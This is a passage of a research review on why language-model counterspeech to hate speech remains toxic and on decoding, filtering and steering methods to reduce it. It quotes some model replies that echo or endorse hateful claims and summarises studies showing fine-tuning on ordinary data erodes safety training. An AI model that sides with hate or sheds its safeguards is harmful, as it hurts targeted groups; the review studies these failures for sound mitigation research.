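Toxicity scores are of little use for judging how a non-abusive reply reads. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,181 human replies with 54,136 from Llama 2. About half of the human replies came from Reddit users who answered hateful posts on their own initiative, and crowd workers wrote the rest. Song and colleagues generated the Llama 2 replies in four ways: with a plain prompt, by prompting for several candidates and selecting one, by pair training, and by reinforcement learning aimed at better conversations.

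A classifier rated politeness from 0 to 7. The generated replies averaged 2.37, slightly higher than the human average of 2.14. About 60% of the replies in each group scored 0 or 1, but 20% of the generated replies scored 6, compared with 12% of the human ones. Two research assistants who rated samples by hand found the Reddit users less polite than either the crowd workers or the models.

In the hand ratings, the pair-trained replies ranged from very polite to impolite but were more polite overall than the replies from prompting alone. Muhammad and colleagues, by contrast, found more toxicity after pair training than with prompting. The two studies used different models and training data, so their results don't necessarily conflict. They also measured different qualities, since a reply can avoid abuse and still sound curt.

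Pair training did make the replies look more human. When the two assistants tried to tell generated replies from human ones, they almost always recognised the prompted replies, with an F1 score of 0.96. Their score for pair-trained replies was only 0.55, little better than guessing, even though they agreed on 94% of the labels. A trained classifier did better, scoring 0.86.

The pair-trained replies also addressed the post more directly. On a scale of 1 to 5 for specificity, most of them scored 3 or 4, while the prompted replies typically scored 3. Crowd workers' replies had a median of 2.5, because many workers reused lines such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable." Reddit users' replies covered the whole scale but most often scored 4 or 5. Crowd workers are an imperfect stand-in for people who choose to reply, because they are more polite but engage less with what the poster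 wrote.

### When generated replies are more toxic than human ones

Most pair-trained models write more toxic replies, usually by a small margin, than crowd workers whom researchers had told to be civil. Large chat models that receive only a prompt do not write more toxic replies than humans, at least when the humans are ordinary social media users.

The best evidence for the second point comes from Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, because people and models answered the same comments. The researchers collected 853 offensive Twitter comments on news articles, each with a reply that another user had posted unprompted. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 and Llama-3 8B write counterspeech to each comment. The human replies had an average score of 0.13 on the HateXplain classifier, while each model's replies averaged between 0.039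 and 0.057.

Human annotators sorted the replies by strategy and also found hostility less common in GPT-4's. They labelled 6.9% of its replies "hostile language", compared with 16.0% of the human replies. Even 6.9% is surprisingly high, given how mild the published examples are ("let's keep our conversation respectful and productive"). Annotators often disagreed about which strategy a reply used, so some of these labels may be wrong.

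GPT-3.5's replies became more toxic when Lin and colleagues gave it human examples. The average score rose from 0.070 without examples to between 0.081 and 0.090 with three to ten. In this part of the experiment, they also asked the model to use the same strategy as the human reply, which was sometimes hostility. The small models changed in a similar way with 20 examples, which suggests that the advantage of chat models shrinks as researchers push them to sound like people.

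The Twitter users' replies scored 0.13, close to the 0.14 to 0.16 for the crowd workers in CrowdCounter. However, the two groups answered different posts, so the scores do not show that spontaneous replies are as calm as those written by crowd workers.

Replies that people write for research can also be aggressive. In the CSEval ratings that Alali and colleagues reused, specialists had scored 1,092 human-written replies for aggressiveness from 1 to 5. They gave 52% a 3, 19% a 4 or 5, and only 8% a 1. These specialists also judged other qualities harshly, so the figures may overstate the aggression. Still, they suggest that a model may be unsafe even if it is no worse than its human examples.

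Results for newer chat models are less clear-cut when the human replies come from careful writers. For *ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026), native speakers of Persian wrote replies to hateful posts, following guidelines that called for respect and empathy. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B also generated replies, with human-written examples in the prompt. Two experts rated the appropriateness of the tone from 1 to 5. The human replies averaged 4.79, slightly above the models' averages of 4.56 to 4.74.

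A toxicity classifier ranked the replies differently. It gave very low toxicity scores to the models' replies, especially Gemini's and Claude's, and moderate scores to those by human writers. Gemini had the lowest tone rating of the four models, even though its replies were among the least toxic. All these differences are small, and annotators corrected the models' replies before adding them to the dataset, which may have improved the ratings.

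These models, the newest large ones in this literature, date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Counterspeech research tends to lag well behind the models people use. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (May 2026) still uses a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to generate its replies. No published study seems to have compared the leading models of late 2026 with human counterspeakers.

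## Why training on hate–reply pairs leaves toxicity in

The people who write training replies usually have instructions to be civil, yet models trained on those replies still insult people, repeat slurs and agree with hate. Researchers have proposed explanations involving the training replies, what the model learned before training on the pairs, and how the decoding procedure selects its output. More than one explanation can apply to the same toxic reply.

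### Imitating hostile replies

Pair training raises the probability of whatever word comes next in the reference reply, and the loss has no term for harm. A model therefore learns from a hostile reference exactly as it learns from a friendly one. In fact, the loss penalises a model that never writes hostile replies if some of the references are hostile. Suppose that 5% of the references for a certain kind of post are hostile, and let p be the probability that the model gives to a hostile reply. The average loss from this choice is

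−0.05 log p − 0.95 log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.05. As p approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. With enough data and training, the model would end up about as hostile as its references.

Spontaneous replies to hate speech are often hostile. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) collected comments on YouTube videos that expressed hatred of Jews, Black people or LGBT people, and found 6,898 that opposed the video. Annotators labelled 2,741 of these, just under 40%, as hostile, a category that included abusive and obscene language. It was the largest of eight categories, about twice the size of the next, which was denouncing the hate. Swear words were also about twice as common in the counterspeech as in the other comments on the same videos.

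A model that imitated these comments perfectly would be hostile four times in ten. However, they are comments on videos rather than hate–reply pairs, and the usual training datasets leave out most hostile replies. Annotators found almost none in CONAN. Saha and colleagues told CrowdCounter's workers not to write hostile replies, yet the workers' replies still average 0.16 on the HateXplain classifier. Of the 3,435 replies, 803 are labelled "shaming". A model that learns to condemn posts from these examples gets no signal from the loss about where condemnation becomes insult.

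Training on hate–reply pairs teaches a model to imitate the human replies, so imitation must account for some of the toxicity. It explains why these models' replies usually score close to the human replies for toxicity, but not why they tend to score slightly higher.

### The hateful post in the input

The model predicts each word of its reply from the hateful post and the reply so far. A post full of slurs makes slurs more likely in the reply, and a post about migrants "invading" makes the language of invasion more likely, even when the reply disagrees with the post. The training replies strengthen this tendency because their writers often quote the words they object to.

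*Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from BART, one of the five older models the team trained on hate–reply pairs. Responding to a post that called Islam "a violent religion that promotes terror and war", BART said that most Muslims are peaceful, then asked, "How can you say this about a religion that promotes terror and war?" The last six words repeat the post's wording and turn the objection into an endorsement of its claim.

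The best measurements of this effect come from ordinary web text. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 English sentences in half, had five models continue each opening half 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic openings and 48% of non-toxic ones. The figures for GPT-3, a far larger model, were 87% and 50%.

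These percentages are much higher than the chance that a single continuation is toxic. If all toxic openings were equally risky, a rate of about 8% per continuation would produce at least one toxic result in 25 tries 88% of the time. For non-toxic openings, the equivalent rate is under 3%. The true averages must be somewhat higher because some openings are riskier than others.

This is strong evidence about general-purpose models from 2020 but weaker evidence about pair-trained ones, because pair training teaches a model to reply as a different speaker rather than finish the same speaker's sentence. The increase that Muhammad and colleagues found with 20 pairs in the prompt is closer to the task, but it does not separate the influence of the posts from that of the replies. A cleaner test would give a pair-trained model two versions of the same post, one with a slur and one without.

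### Agreement learned from online conversation

Models trained on online conversations can also learn to agree with offensive comments. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half at random and half from those whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. They had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add a reply to each thread, and crowd workers labelled whether each comment agreed with the earlier ones.

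Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments but only 13% of the safe ones. An automated analysis of 5 million threads also found that users were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment often ignore it, so sympathisers are overrepresented among those who reply. Replies from both DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The threads contained roughly one case of open disagreement for every 40 neutral ones, so training data drawn from such conversations contains very little counterspeech.

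DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. The filtering apparently reduced the model's profanity, but a model can still agree with a hateful comment without swearing.

Further training on inoffensive conversation can even make a chatbot agree with offensive comments more often. Baheti and his co-authors trained DialoGPT on replies that a classifier had marked as safe, then tested it on threads that ended with an offensive comment. According to their classifiers, offensive replies fell from 30% to 16%, but replies that agreed with the comment rose from 14% to 18%. Human annotators found a similar pattern in Blender, a Facebook chatbot with extra training on polite conversations. They judged 14% of Blender's replies offensive, compared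 with 26% of DialoGPT's, but judged 26% to be in agreement, compared with 21% of DialoGPT's. Blender often began with friendly phrases like "I know right?"

Training DialoGPT on replies that were both safe and neutral reduced both offensiveness and agreement, though annotators still judged that 17% of its replies agreed. The crowd workers often disagreed about these labels, but the gap between 42% and 13% is too large to be noise.

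Training on hate–reply pairs should weaken DialoGPT's tendency to agree with hateful posts, because nearly all the reference replies oppose the post. Baheti and colleagues could not test this, since they found too few disagreeing replies to train on. Their results show why DialoGPT is a poor starting point for counterspeech, but not how much of this tendency remains after training on pairs.

### Misreading the post

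Some models side with a hateful post because they misunderstand it or fail to follow the task. The clearest case is the smallest SmolLM. Raters judged that over a third of its replies supported the hate. In another example from Muhammad and colleagues, a post called for a ban on all gay people, and the reply explained why this would be "an effective way" to remove homophobic remarks from social media. The model had apparently lost track of what the post wanted to ban. Raters disagreed on whether the reply was gibberish, irrelevant or relevant.

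Such replies became less common as the SmolLM models got larger, as we would expect if limited ability were the cause. Some, such as "I completely agree", could also come from a learned habit of agreeing. But the smallest model's many gibberish or irrelevant replies suggest a general failure to understand.

These ratings cover only prompted replies, but examples such as BART's reply about Islam suggest that the same problem occurs after pair training. In another example from Tekiroğlu and colleagues, a post blamed migrants for the migrant crisis, and DialoGPT's reply accused the poster of blaming Muslims, whom the post hadn't mentioned. Pair training therefore does not always prevent misreadings, though these examples are too few to show how common misreadings are.

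### What pretraining leaves behind

Before pair training, a model has learned from a huge amount of text, some of it abusive. Gehman and colleagues estimated that roughly 340,000 of the 8 million documents in GPT-2's training data (4.3%) were toxic according to Perspective. At least 40,000 of the documents had been linked on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

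Later training lowers the probability of abusive words mainly in contexts that resemble the new examples, so the old probabilities can remain in other contexts. Gehman et al. trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents from a balanced set of about 150,000 web pages. Before this training, 88% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 59% afterward. For non-toxic prompts, the share fell from 48% to 23%.

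Pair training uses far less text than training on clean web pages. Each web page contained more than 128 words or word fragments, so even half of the set would contain nearly ten million of them. The 2,147 replies in CrowdCounter's training portion total only about 44,000 words. If GPT-2 remained so toxic after training on millions of words of clean text, about two thousand short replies are unlikely to remove all of its toxicity.

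Pair training, however, only has to change how the model answers hateful posts, and a small dataset may be enough for that. The web-text experiment may also overstate the benefit of clean data, because Perspective both selected the clean documents and scored the results. The experiment is good evidence that toxicity can survive further training, but only indirect evidence of how much survives pair training.

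### Sampling unlikely words

Sampling occasionally picks words to which the model gives a low probability. Even if toxic replies are rare, an operator who always asks for several drafts will see them fairly often. If 2% of a model's replies are toxic and a tool draws five independently, the chance that at least one is toxic is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 25 draws, it is about 40%.

Tekiroğlu and colleagues found that replies were more toxic when the decoding method stuck to probable words. They trained five models on MultiCONAN and compared four decoding methods. Beam search, which does not sample, keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step and returns the most probable complete one. Top-k sampling draws each word from the 40 most probable, and nucleus sampling used a threshold of 0.92. The fourth method applied both limits. The table gives average Perspective scores and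 two trained annotators' ratings of how well the replies suited the post and followed counterspeech guidelines.

| Decoding method | Toxicity | Suitability (1–5) | Sentences per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.398 | 3.94 | 1.7 |
| Nucleus | 0.381 | 3.15 | 2.1 |
| Top-k | 0.374 | 3.16 | 2.1 |
| Top-k and nucleus combined | 0.352 | 3.32 | 1.9 |

The different mixes of models across methods in this sample don't explain the result. If we give each model equal weight, beam search still has an average toxicity of 0.40, compared with 0.35 to 0.38 for the other methods. However, beam search had the highest toxicity for only three of the five models and the lowest for BERT, and some of the groups contained only a few dozen replies.

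The result also does not show that sampling is safe. For each post, the researchers kept only the candidate from each model that was most similar to a human reply, which would have removed many of the strange or abusive ones. Rare replies also have little effect on an average, even if they are much worse than the rest.

Beam search's higher toxicity scores may not reflect hostility, since the annotators found its replies the most suitable. These replies were often short and generic, like "The vast majority of Muslims in the world are peaceful". Naming the group may have raised their Perspective scores, especially when there was little other text. Among the three sampling methods, the one that excluded the most words had the lowest toxicity. This is consistent with the sampling explanation, but the differences are small.

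Whatever its effect on the average, sampling can only bring out text to which the model already gives some probability.

### Losing earlier safety training

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its safety training even when every new example is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this with Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained both models on public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then tested them on 330 requests that the model developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the responses for harmfulness.

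After one pass through the first collection, the share of responses with the worst possible grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increases with a second collection were smaller but still large. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training on helpful answers may conflict with training on caution.

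*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that, in experiments from September 2026, training on just 100 ordinary examples caused large losses of safety in two model families. Two other abilities the models had learned declined much less. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) treats this fragility as established and aims to estimate how much each training example contributes to it.

Training doesn't always make a model less safe, because some examples do far more damage than others. *DataShield* (2026) ranks ordinary training examples by how much they are likely to weaken safety. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-risk examples became safer than they were before training.

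These experiments differ from counterspeech research both in subject and in what they measure. They test whether a model complies with dangerous requests, which doesn't determine whether it is rude. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured toxicity itself and found that a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary data could significantly change how often Gemma, Llama and Phi models produced toxic text. Toxicity also varied unpredictably among versions that other people had fine-tuned and shared.

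Hate–reply pairs also resemble safety training more than everyday instructions do, because the input is a hateful post and the output opposes it. When Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 refusal examples into the everyday data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful responses fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. Hate–reply pairs might offer similar partial protection, although they teach a model to argue rather than refuse.

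The CrowdCounter results are consistent with some loss of safety. Saha and colleagues trained chat versions of Llama, and the trained models' replies were slightly more toxic than the crowd workers' replies. Without toxicity scores from before training, we can't tell whether training on pairs made the models more toxic.

### Why the effect depends on the starting model

The studies seem to conflict on whether training on civil text makes a model less toxic. It lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 and the offensiveness of DialoGPT. In separate studies that used the same classifier, a version of Flan-T5 had a toxicity score of 0.20 on Gab posts without training on hate–reply pairs and 0.14 with it, though its score on Reddit posts was 0.16 either way. But in the experiments by Muhammad and colleagues, the scores of Gemma and the two Llama models rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 0.09 after training.

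These results make sense together if pair training moves each model towards the toxicity of its references. Training would then reduce toxicity in models that start above that level and increase it in models that start below. Safety training matters because it gives a model very low toxicity to start with. The same shift towards the references would also explain why all six small models finished with nearly the same score.

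DialoGPT only partly fits this account. It had little safety training, but its toxicity score on Reddit posts started low because it mostly failed to engage with them. Training on hate–reply pairs raised its score, as expected, but to well above the crowd workers' score. Something besides imitation must have contributed, perhaps slurs copied from the posts or abusive language left over from pretraining.

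This reconciliation is an inference from studies that used different models, data, prompts and classifiers. Even the six small models do not provide a clean before-and-after comparison, because it is unclear which versions the researchers trained. The researchers also trained the models for only one pass through the data and compressed them afterwards.

If this account is right, imitation alone could explain the increase for Gemma and Llama, without any general loss of safety. Imitation should stop raising a model's toxicity score at about the level of the references, and it need not change how the model behaves in other conversations. A general loss of safety could push the score past that level, and could also make the model ruder elsewhere or more willing to help with dangerous requests. Muhammad and colleagues did not report a toxicity score for the references or test the models on other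 tasks.

The six models ended with similar toxicity scores, which suggests that they were imitating the replies they were trained on. A loss of safety training would not by itself bring different models to the same level. Some of the increase could also come from more frequent mentions of the groups under attack, but probably not all of it, because the researchers read the pair-trained models' replies and found some that people might consider hostile or confrontational.

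## Steering word choice while the reply is generated

Steered decoding adjusts a model's word probabilities at each step of writing the reply, without changing its weights. Saha and colleagues used this method to build CounterGeDi in 2022. The tables in their paper show how much of the improvement came from controlling toxicity.

### How CounterGeDi reweights each word

DialoGPT, after pair training, reads the hateful post and the reply so far and gives a probability for each possible next word. A second model, the controller, then estimates how likely the reply would be to count as non-toxic with that word added. The controller is a version of GPT-2 that Saha and colleagues trained on about 143,000 comments from one of Jigsaw's Kaggle competitions, 10% of them toxic. The program multiplies the two numbers:

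new P(word) ∝ P(word) × P(non-toxic | reply so far + word)ʷ

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1, and w sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a reply has reached "Blaming a whole religion is" and only three words can follow (the first two columns of numbers are invented).

| Next word | DialoGPT's probability | Non-toxic estimate | Steered, w = 1 | Steered, w = 2 |
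|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiotic | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| wrong | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| unfair | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

For "idiotic" with w = 1, the product is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. Dividing this by the sum of the three products, 0.61, gives about 0.05. The model would write "idiotic" in 3 in 10 replies without steering, about 1 in 20 with w = 1, and about 1 in 160 with w = 2.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) calculates the non-toxic estimates with Bayes' rule. The controller can predict the next word of a toxic comment or a non-toxic one, depending on a label at the start of its input. If it gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.09 under the toxic label and 0.01 under the non-toxic label, and nothing earlier in the reply favours either label, the non-toxic estimate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. An ordinary classifier would have to process the reply once for every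 word in the vocabulary, often more than 20,000 times per step. GeDi needs only two passes per step, one for each label, because each pass gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

GeDi is fairly fast. In tests by Krause and colleagues, a large version of GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token (a word or word fragment) on its own and 0.095 seconds with GeDi. An earlier method called PPLM, which uses a classifier to repeatedly adjust the model's internal state, took 3.1 seconds. Human raters gave GPT-2's continuations of online comments an average toxicity of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 3. Two versions of GeDi reduced this to 1.17 and 1.13 with no loss of linguistic quality.

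A polite opening can weaken this kind of steering. Suppose that, after the earlier words, the controller puts the odds that the reply is non-toxic at 99 to 1. "Idiotic" is nine times as likely in a toxic comment, so adding it cuts the odds to 11 to 1, which is still an estimated 0.92 probability of being non-toxic. With w = 1, the probability of generating "idiotic" would fall only from 0.30 to 0.28. GeDi's full formula averages the evidence over the length of the text, which keeps the evidence from earlier words from accumulating, but also makes each new word count for less as the reply gets longer.

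### How much calmer the replies became

Saha and colleagues applied this steering to DialoGPT models they had trained on CONAN, Reddit and Gab pairs. Besides toxicity, they built controllers for politeness and four emotions, including joy. To combine several controllers, the program multiplies in their estimates, giving each its own weight. The table gives average non-toxic scores from the HateXplain classifier, where higher is better.

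| Controllers in use | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, politeness and joy | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Politeness and joy | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Toxicity control alone raised the score by 0.04 or 0.05. In relative terms, the average toxicity score fell by 11% on CONAN, 28% on Reddit and 21% on Gab. Scores are comparable only within a column.

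Saha and colleagues found that adding controllers for politeness and joy helped further. With those in place, removing the toxicity controller lowered the scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. Politeness and joy without any toxicity control did as well as toxicity control alone on Reddit and Gab, and better on CONAN.

The removal test probably understates the toxicity controller's effect, though. The controller's weight was 1 when used alone but only 0.3 in the three-way mix. In the example above, w = 0.3 would leave "idiotic" with a probability of about 0.19, so removing the controller took away little steering. According to the paper's settings, removing it also raised the weights on the other two controllers to 0.5 each. The toxicity controller had a larger effect when it counteracted an angry tone. Removing it from a mix with politeness and anger worsened the score by 0.03 on both Reddit and Gab.

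Steering replies away from toxicity did not make them obviously worse. Saha and colleagues measured fluency with a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. The average score rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on CONAN and from 0.80 to 0.85 on Gab, but fell from 0.75 to 0.72 on Reddit. They also used BLEU-2, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and two-word sequences the replies share with the human references. It rose from 12.7 to 13.8 on CONAN, from 6.9 to 8.1 on Reddit and from 7.7 to 8.7 on Gab.

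Saha and colleagues use BLEU-2 to measure relevance, but a reply can share many words with a reference simply because both use stock phrases. In one of their examples, a post contains a slur for disabled people, and the unsteered reply objects that "The R word is highly offensive". The reply steered towards joy doesn't object to the slur and ends with "keep hydrated npcs". Another joyful reply, to a post abusing Jews, complains about a word used for Muslims. Replies like these would score as low in toxicity but fail as counterspeech, so some of the gain from adding joy may come from changing the subject.

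### A weak controller and no human check

The toxicity controller performed much worse than the others. On test comments its F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.93 for politeness and at least 0.94 for the emotions. Its accuracy was 0.85, but a model that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 0.96, because only 4% of the test comments were toxic. These figures fit a controller that catches about three-quarters of toxic comments but is wrong roughly four out of five times when it labels a comment toxic.

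A false alarm does less damage in steering than it would in moderation, because only differences between candidate words matter. If the controller gives every candidate the same low estimate, the estimates cancel when the program rescales the probabilities, and the probabilities stay the same. But a controller that so often confuses harmless comments with toxic ones will also penalise some harmless words, possibly including the names of groups. If it steered replies away from "Muslims", HateXplain may have scored them as less toxic for that reason. Counting how often the steered replies name the group under attack would show whether this happened.

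The steering also starts late, because Saha and colleagues let DialoGPT write the first ten tokens unsteered to give the controller some text to work from. If the replies were about as long as the 21-word human replies in CONAN, nearly half of each was unsteered. That is about enough room for an insult like Llama-2's "You are a disgrace to the sport and to humanity", which is ten words long.

Five annotators rated replies for politeness and the four emotions, but Saha and colleagues left out detoxification because its scores with and without steering were so close. The politeness ratings agreed with the classifier, rising from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5 on Reddit and from 2.2 to 3.2 on Gab. For joy on CONAN, the classifier's average nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.34, but the annotators' rating fell from 2.5 to 1.0. That disagreement could be chance, since there were only 20 sets of replies for each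 attribute and dataset. Still, the 0.04 rise in the detoxification score on HateXplain is a much smaller change, and there is no good reason to assume that readers would notice it.

Saha and colleagues fixed the weight at 1 for single attributes, so their results show the effect of mild steering. A higher weight might have made a visible difference, since Krause and colleagues recommend weights above 1 for stronger steering.

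### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer with two separate models. The "expert" learns from non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" from toxic ones. At each step, all three models, including the one being steered, give every word a raw score, or logit, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities. Writing z for the main model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the new probabilities are

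softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as multiplying each word's original probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α and rescaling. The strength α plays the part of w.

The DExperts ratio has no upper limit, so it can promote a word, whereas GeDi's multiplier is a probability and can never exceed 1. Suppose that, by the expert's and anti-expert's estimates, "idiotic" is nine times more likely in toxic comments, while "wrong" is nine times and "unfair" four times more likely in non-toxic ones. These figures match the estimates in the earlier table. With α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used, the probability of "idiotic" falls to 0.0002 and that of "wrong" rises from 0.20 to 0.67, making it more likely than "unfair". To avoid promoting words that don't fit, the program considers only those to which the main model already gives a fairly high probability.

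Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic opening passages from web text, generating 25 continuations for each. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a larger language model assigns the text a low probability.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

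DExperts was less toxic and more fluent than GeDi. In human comparisons of single continuations, raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. The human result looks much weaker than the drop from 52.0% to 12.8% because most single continuations are harmless with or without steering, so raters had few differences to find.

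The method needs little training data. An expert and anti-expert trained on about 650 comments each reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Mathew and colleagues labelled over four times as many hostile replies to hateful YouTube videos, which would be enough to train an anti-expert on hostile counterspeech. Pairing it with an expert trained on civil counterspeech could isolate hostility, because both models would oppose the hate and that shared tendency would largely cancel out.

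### Banned words

The simplest constraint is a list of words that the model may never write. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every listed profanity, slur and swear word to zero, whatever the context. Even this takes some care, because models assemble words from fragments called tokens. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) turned a list of bad words into 871 tokens, some of which are bad only in combination with others. Banning each token separately would also remove innocent words.

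In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding a list to steering. Their method, SASA, uses the main model's internal representation of the text to classify toxicity, so it needs no second language model. They tested it on Llama-2 with openings chosen because they reliably lead models to produce toxic text.

| Method | Average toxicity of the worst continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
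|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.87 | 5.3 |
| SASA | 0.43 | 7.2 |
| SASA and 403 banned words | 0.18 | 19.7 |

The list more than halved the remaining toxicity, but perplexity almost tripled. Part of that increase may be unavoidable here, because many of these openings are full of swearing. A swear word is often the most likely continuation, so replacing it with any other word raises perplexity. Perplexity might rise less for replies to hateful posts, since a reply comes from a new speaker.

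Existing lists block words that counterspeech needs. One widely used list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting bad words, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), and it contains "sex" as well as slurs. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences that common lists would catch, including one that only reports that a man called a woman a terrorist. The listed words include "gays", "violence" and "terrorist". A model barred from using them could not write "Most Muslims have never met a terrorist", and a ban on slurs would also prevent it from quoting a slur to object to it.

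GeDi and DExperts are more flexible than a word list, because they can give the same word a different estimate in a different context. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a woman has rejected a man's advances, and the sentence breaks off after saying that he "grabbed". The anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, though neither would appear on a list. But even a quoted slur will usually get a low estimate, because slurs are much more common in toxic comments than in other comments, unless the training data contain plenty of people objecting to slurs.

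Hostility in polite words is even harder to prevent. "I'm sure your parents did the best they could with you" is an insult, but none of its words is much more likely in a toxic comment than in a harmless one at the point where it occurs. The insult becomes clear only once the reply has ended. Polite agreement with hate is a worse problem, because CounterGeDi's toxicity controller never receives the hateful post. If DialoGPT has written "I completely" and is choosing between "agree" and "despise", the controller will probably favour "agree", whatever the post says. This kind of steering could therefore make a model agree with hateful posts more often while its toxicity score improves, and Saha and colleagues did not measure agreement. Giving the controller the post as well as the reply would be an obvious improvement, but the controller would then need training examples in which the right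 answer depends on the post.

### Steering a model's internal activations

Newer work often changes the model's internal state before it produces any word probabilities. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run toxic and non-toxic examples through the model, find the average difference between the two sets of activations, and call that difference v. During generation, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at a chosen layer:

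new h = h + αv

The model then continues as if the text so far had been a little more like the non-toxic examples. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes this contrast as the typical way to find a direction. It proposes instead estimating, for each text, which small change to the input representation would lower a toxicity score.

In *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026) report the test closest to counterspeech, their entry to a competition for replies to sexist statements. They steered Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, using differences between biased sentences and inclusive rewrites. A language model judged the entries, and human experts checked some of its decisions. The system scored 85% for politeness and for coherence with the statement, but 65% for quality and relevance, and came sixth out of seven.

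Its outputs show both kinds of failure. Given "Boys are careless", the steered model replied that "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which removed the sexism by extending the insult to everyone. It turned "Girls are naive" into a claim that people of all gender identities "possess innocence and vulnerability". All 47 outputs that Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan examined began with the same five words, and in two of them strong steering ran words together, as in "exhibitaggression".

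They assigned all 47 outputs to a category of failure, which is too harsh for counterspeech. They partly judged the outputs as minimal rewrites of the original sentence, so "People of all gender identities can excel in STEM fields" counts as a failure because it replaces "science" with a broader term. It is a reasonable answer to "Girls are bad at science". The results also can't show what the steering contributed, since the paper gives no scores for the same model and prompt without steering.

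Tests outside counterspeech confirm that stronger steering makes text less relevant and fluent. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and compared methods at the same level of similarity between opening and continuation, because any method can lower toxicity by drifting off the subject. The paper's own method averaged a toxicity of 0.037 at one similarity level and 0.018 at its strongest setting. The paper also found that replacing the model's whole internal state at every word lets small errors build up over the text. Counterspeech studies would benefit from comparing methods in the same way, with replies matched on how directly they answer the post.

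For a modern chat model, a good prompt may work better than any of these methods. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B for matching the toxicity profile of each user's preferred response. A safety instruction with a few examples closed 47% of the gap, compared with 35% for activation steering, 34% for classifier-guided decoding and 29% for a version of DExperts. However, the prompt had the lowest score on a test of general knowledge. Activation steering gave by far the most consistent results between runs. The DExperts version, which used prompts instead of separately trained models, kept the most knowledge and had the lowest perplexity.

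Diaconescu and colleagues steered models to match a user's preferences, which differs from writing calm counterspeech, but one of their examples is directly relevant. Asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model focused on "conquests, wars, and conflicts". With classifier-guided decoding, it focused on "compassion, tolerance, and coexistence", and the gap on the identity-attack score shrank by 98%. The steering changed the answer's content as well as its tone. Someone replying to a post about religious violence may need to discuss that violence to rebut the claim, and Diaconescu and colleagues warn that overly cautious steering can suppress counterspeech.

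## Filtering training data and choosing among candidate replies

A filter accepts or rejects whole replies, unlike steering, which changes a reply word by word. Developers can filter before training, to keep hostile or poor replies out of the hate–reply pairs, or after generation, to discard bad drafts before anyone sees them.

### The editing loop behind MultiCONAN

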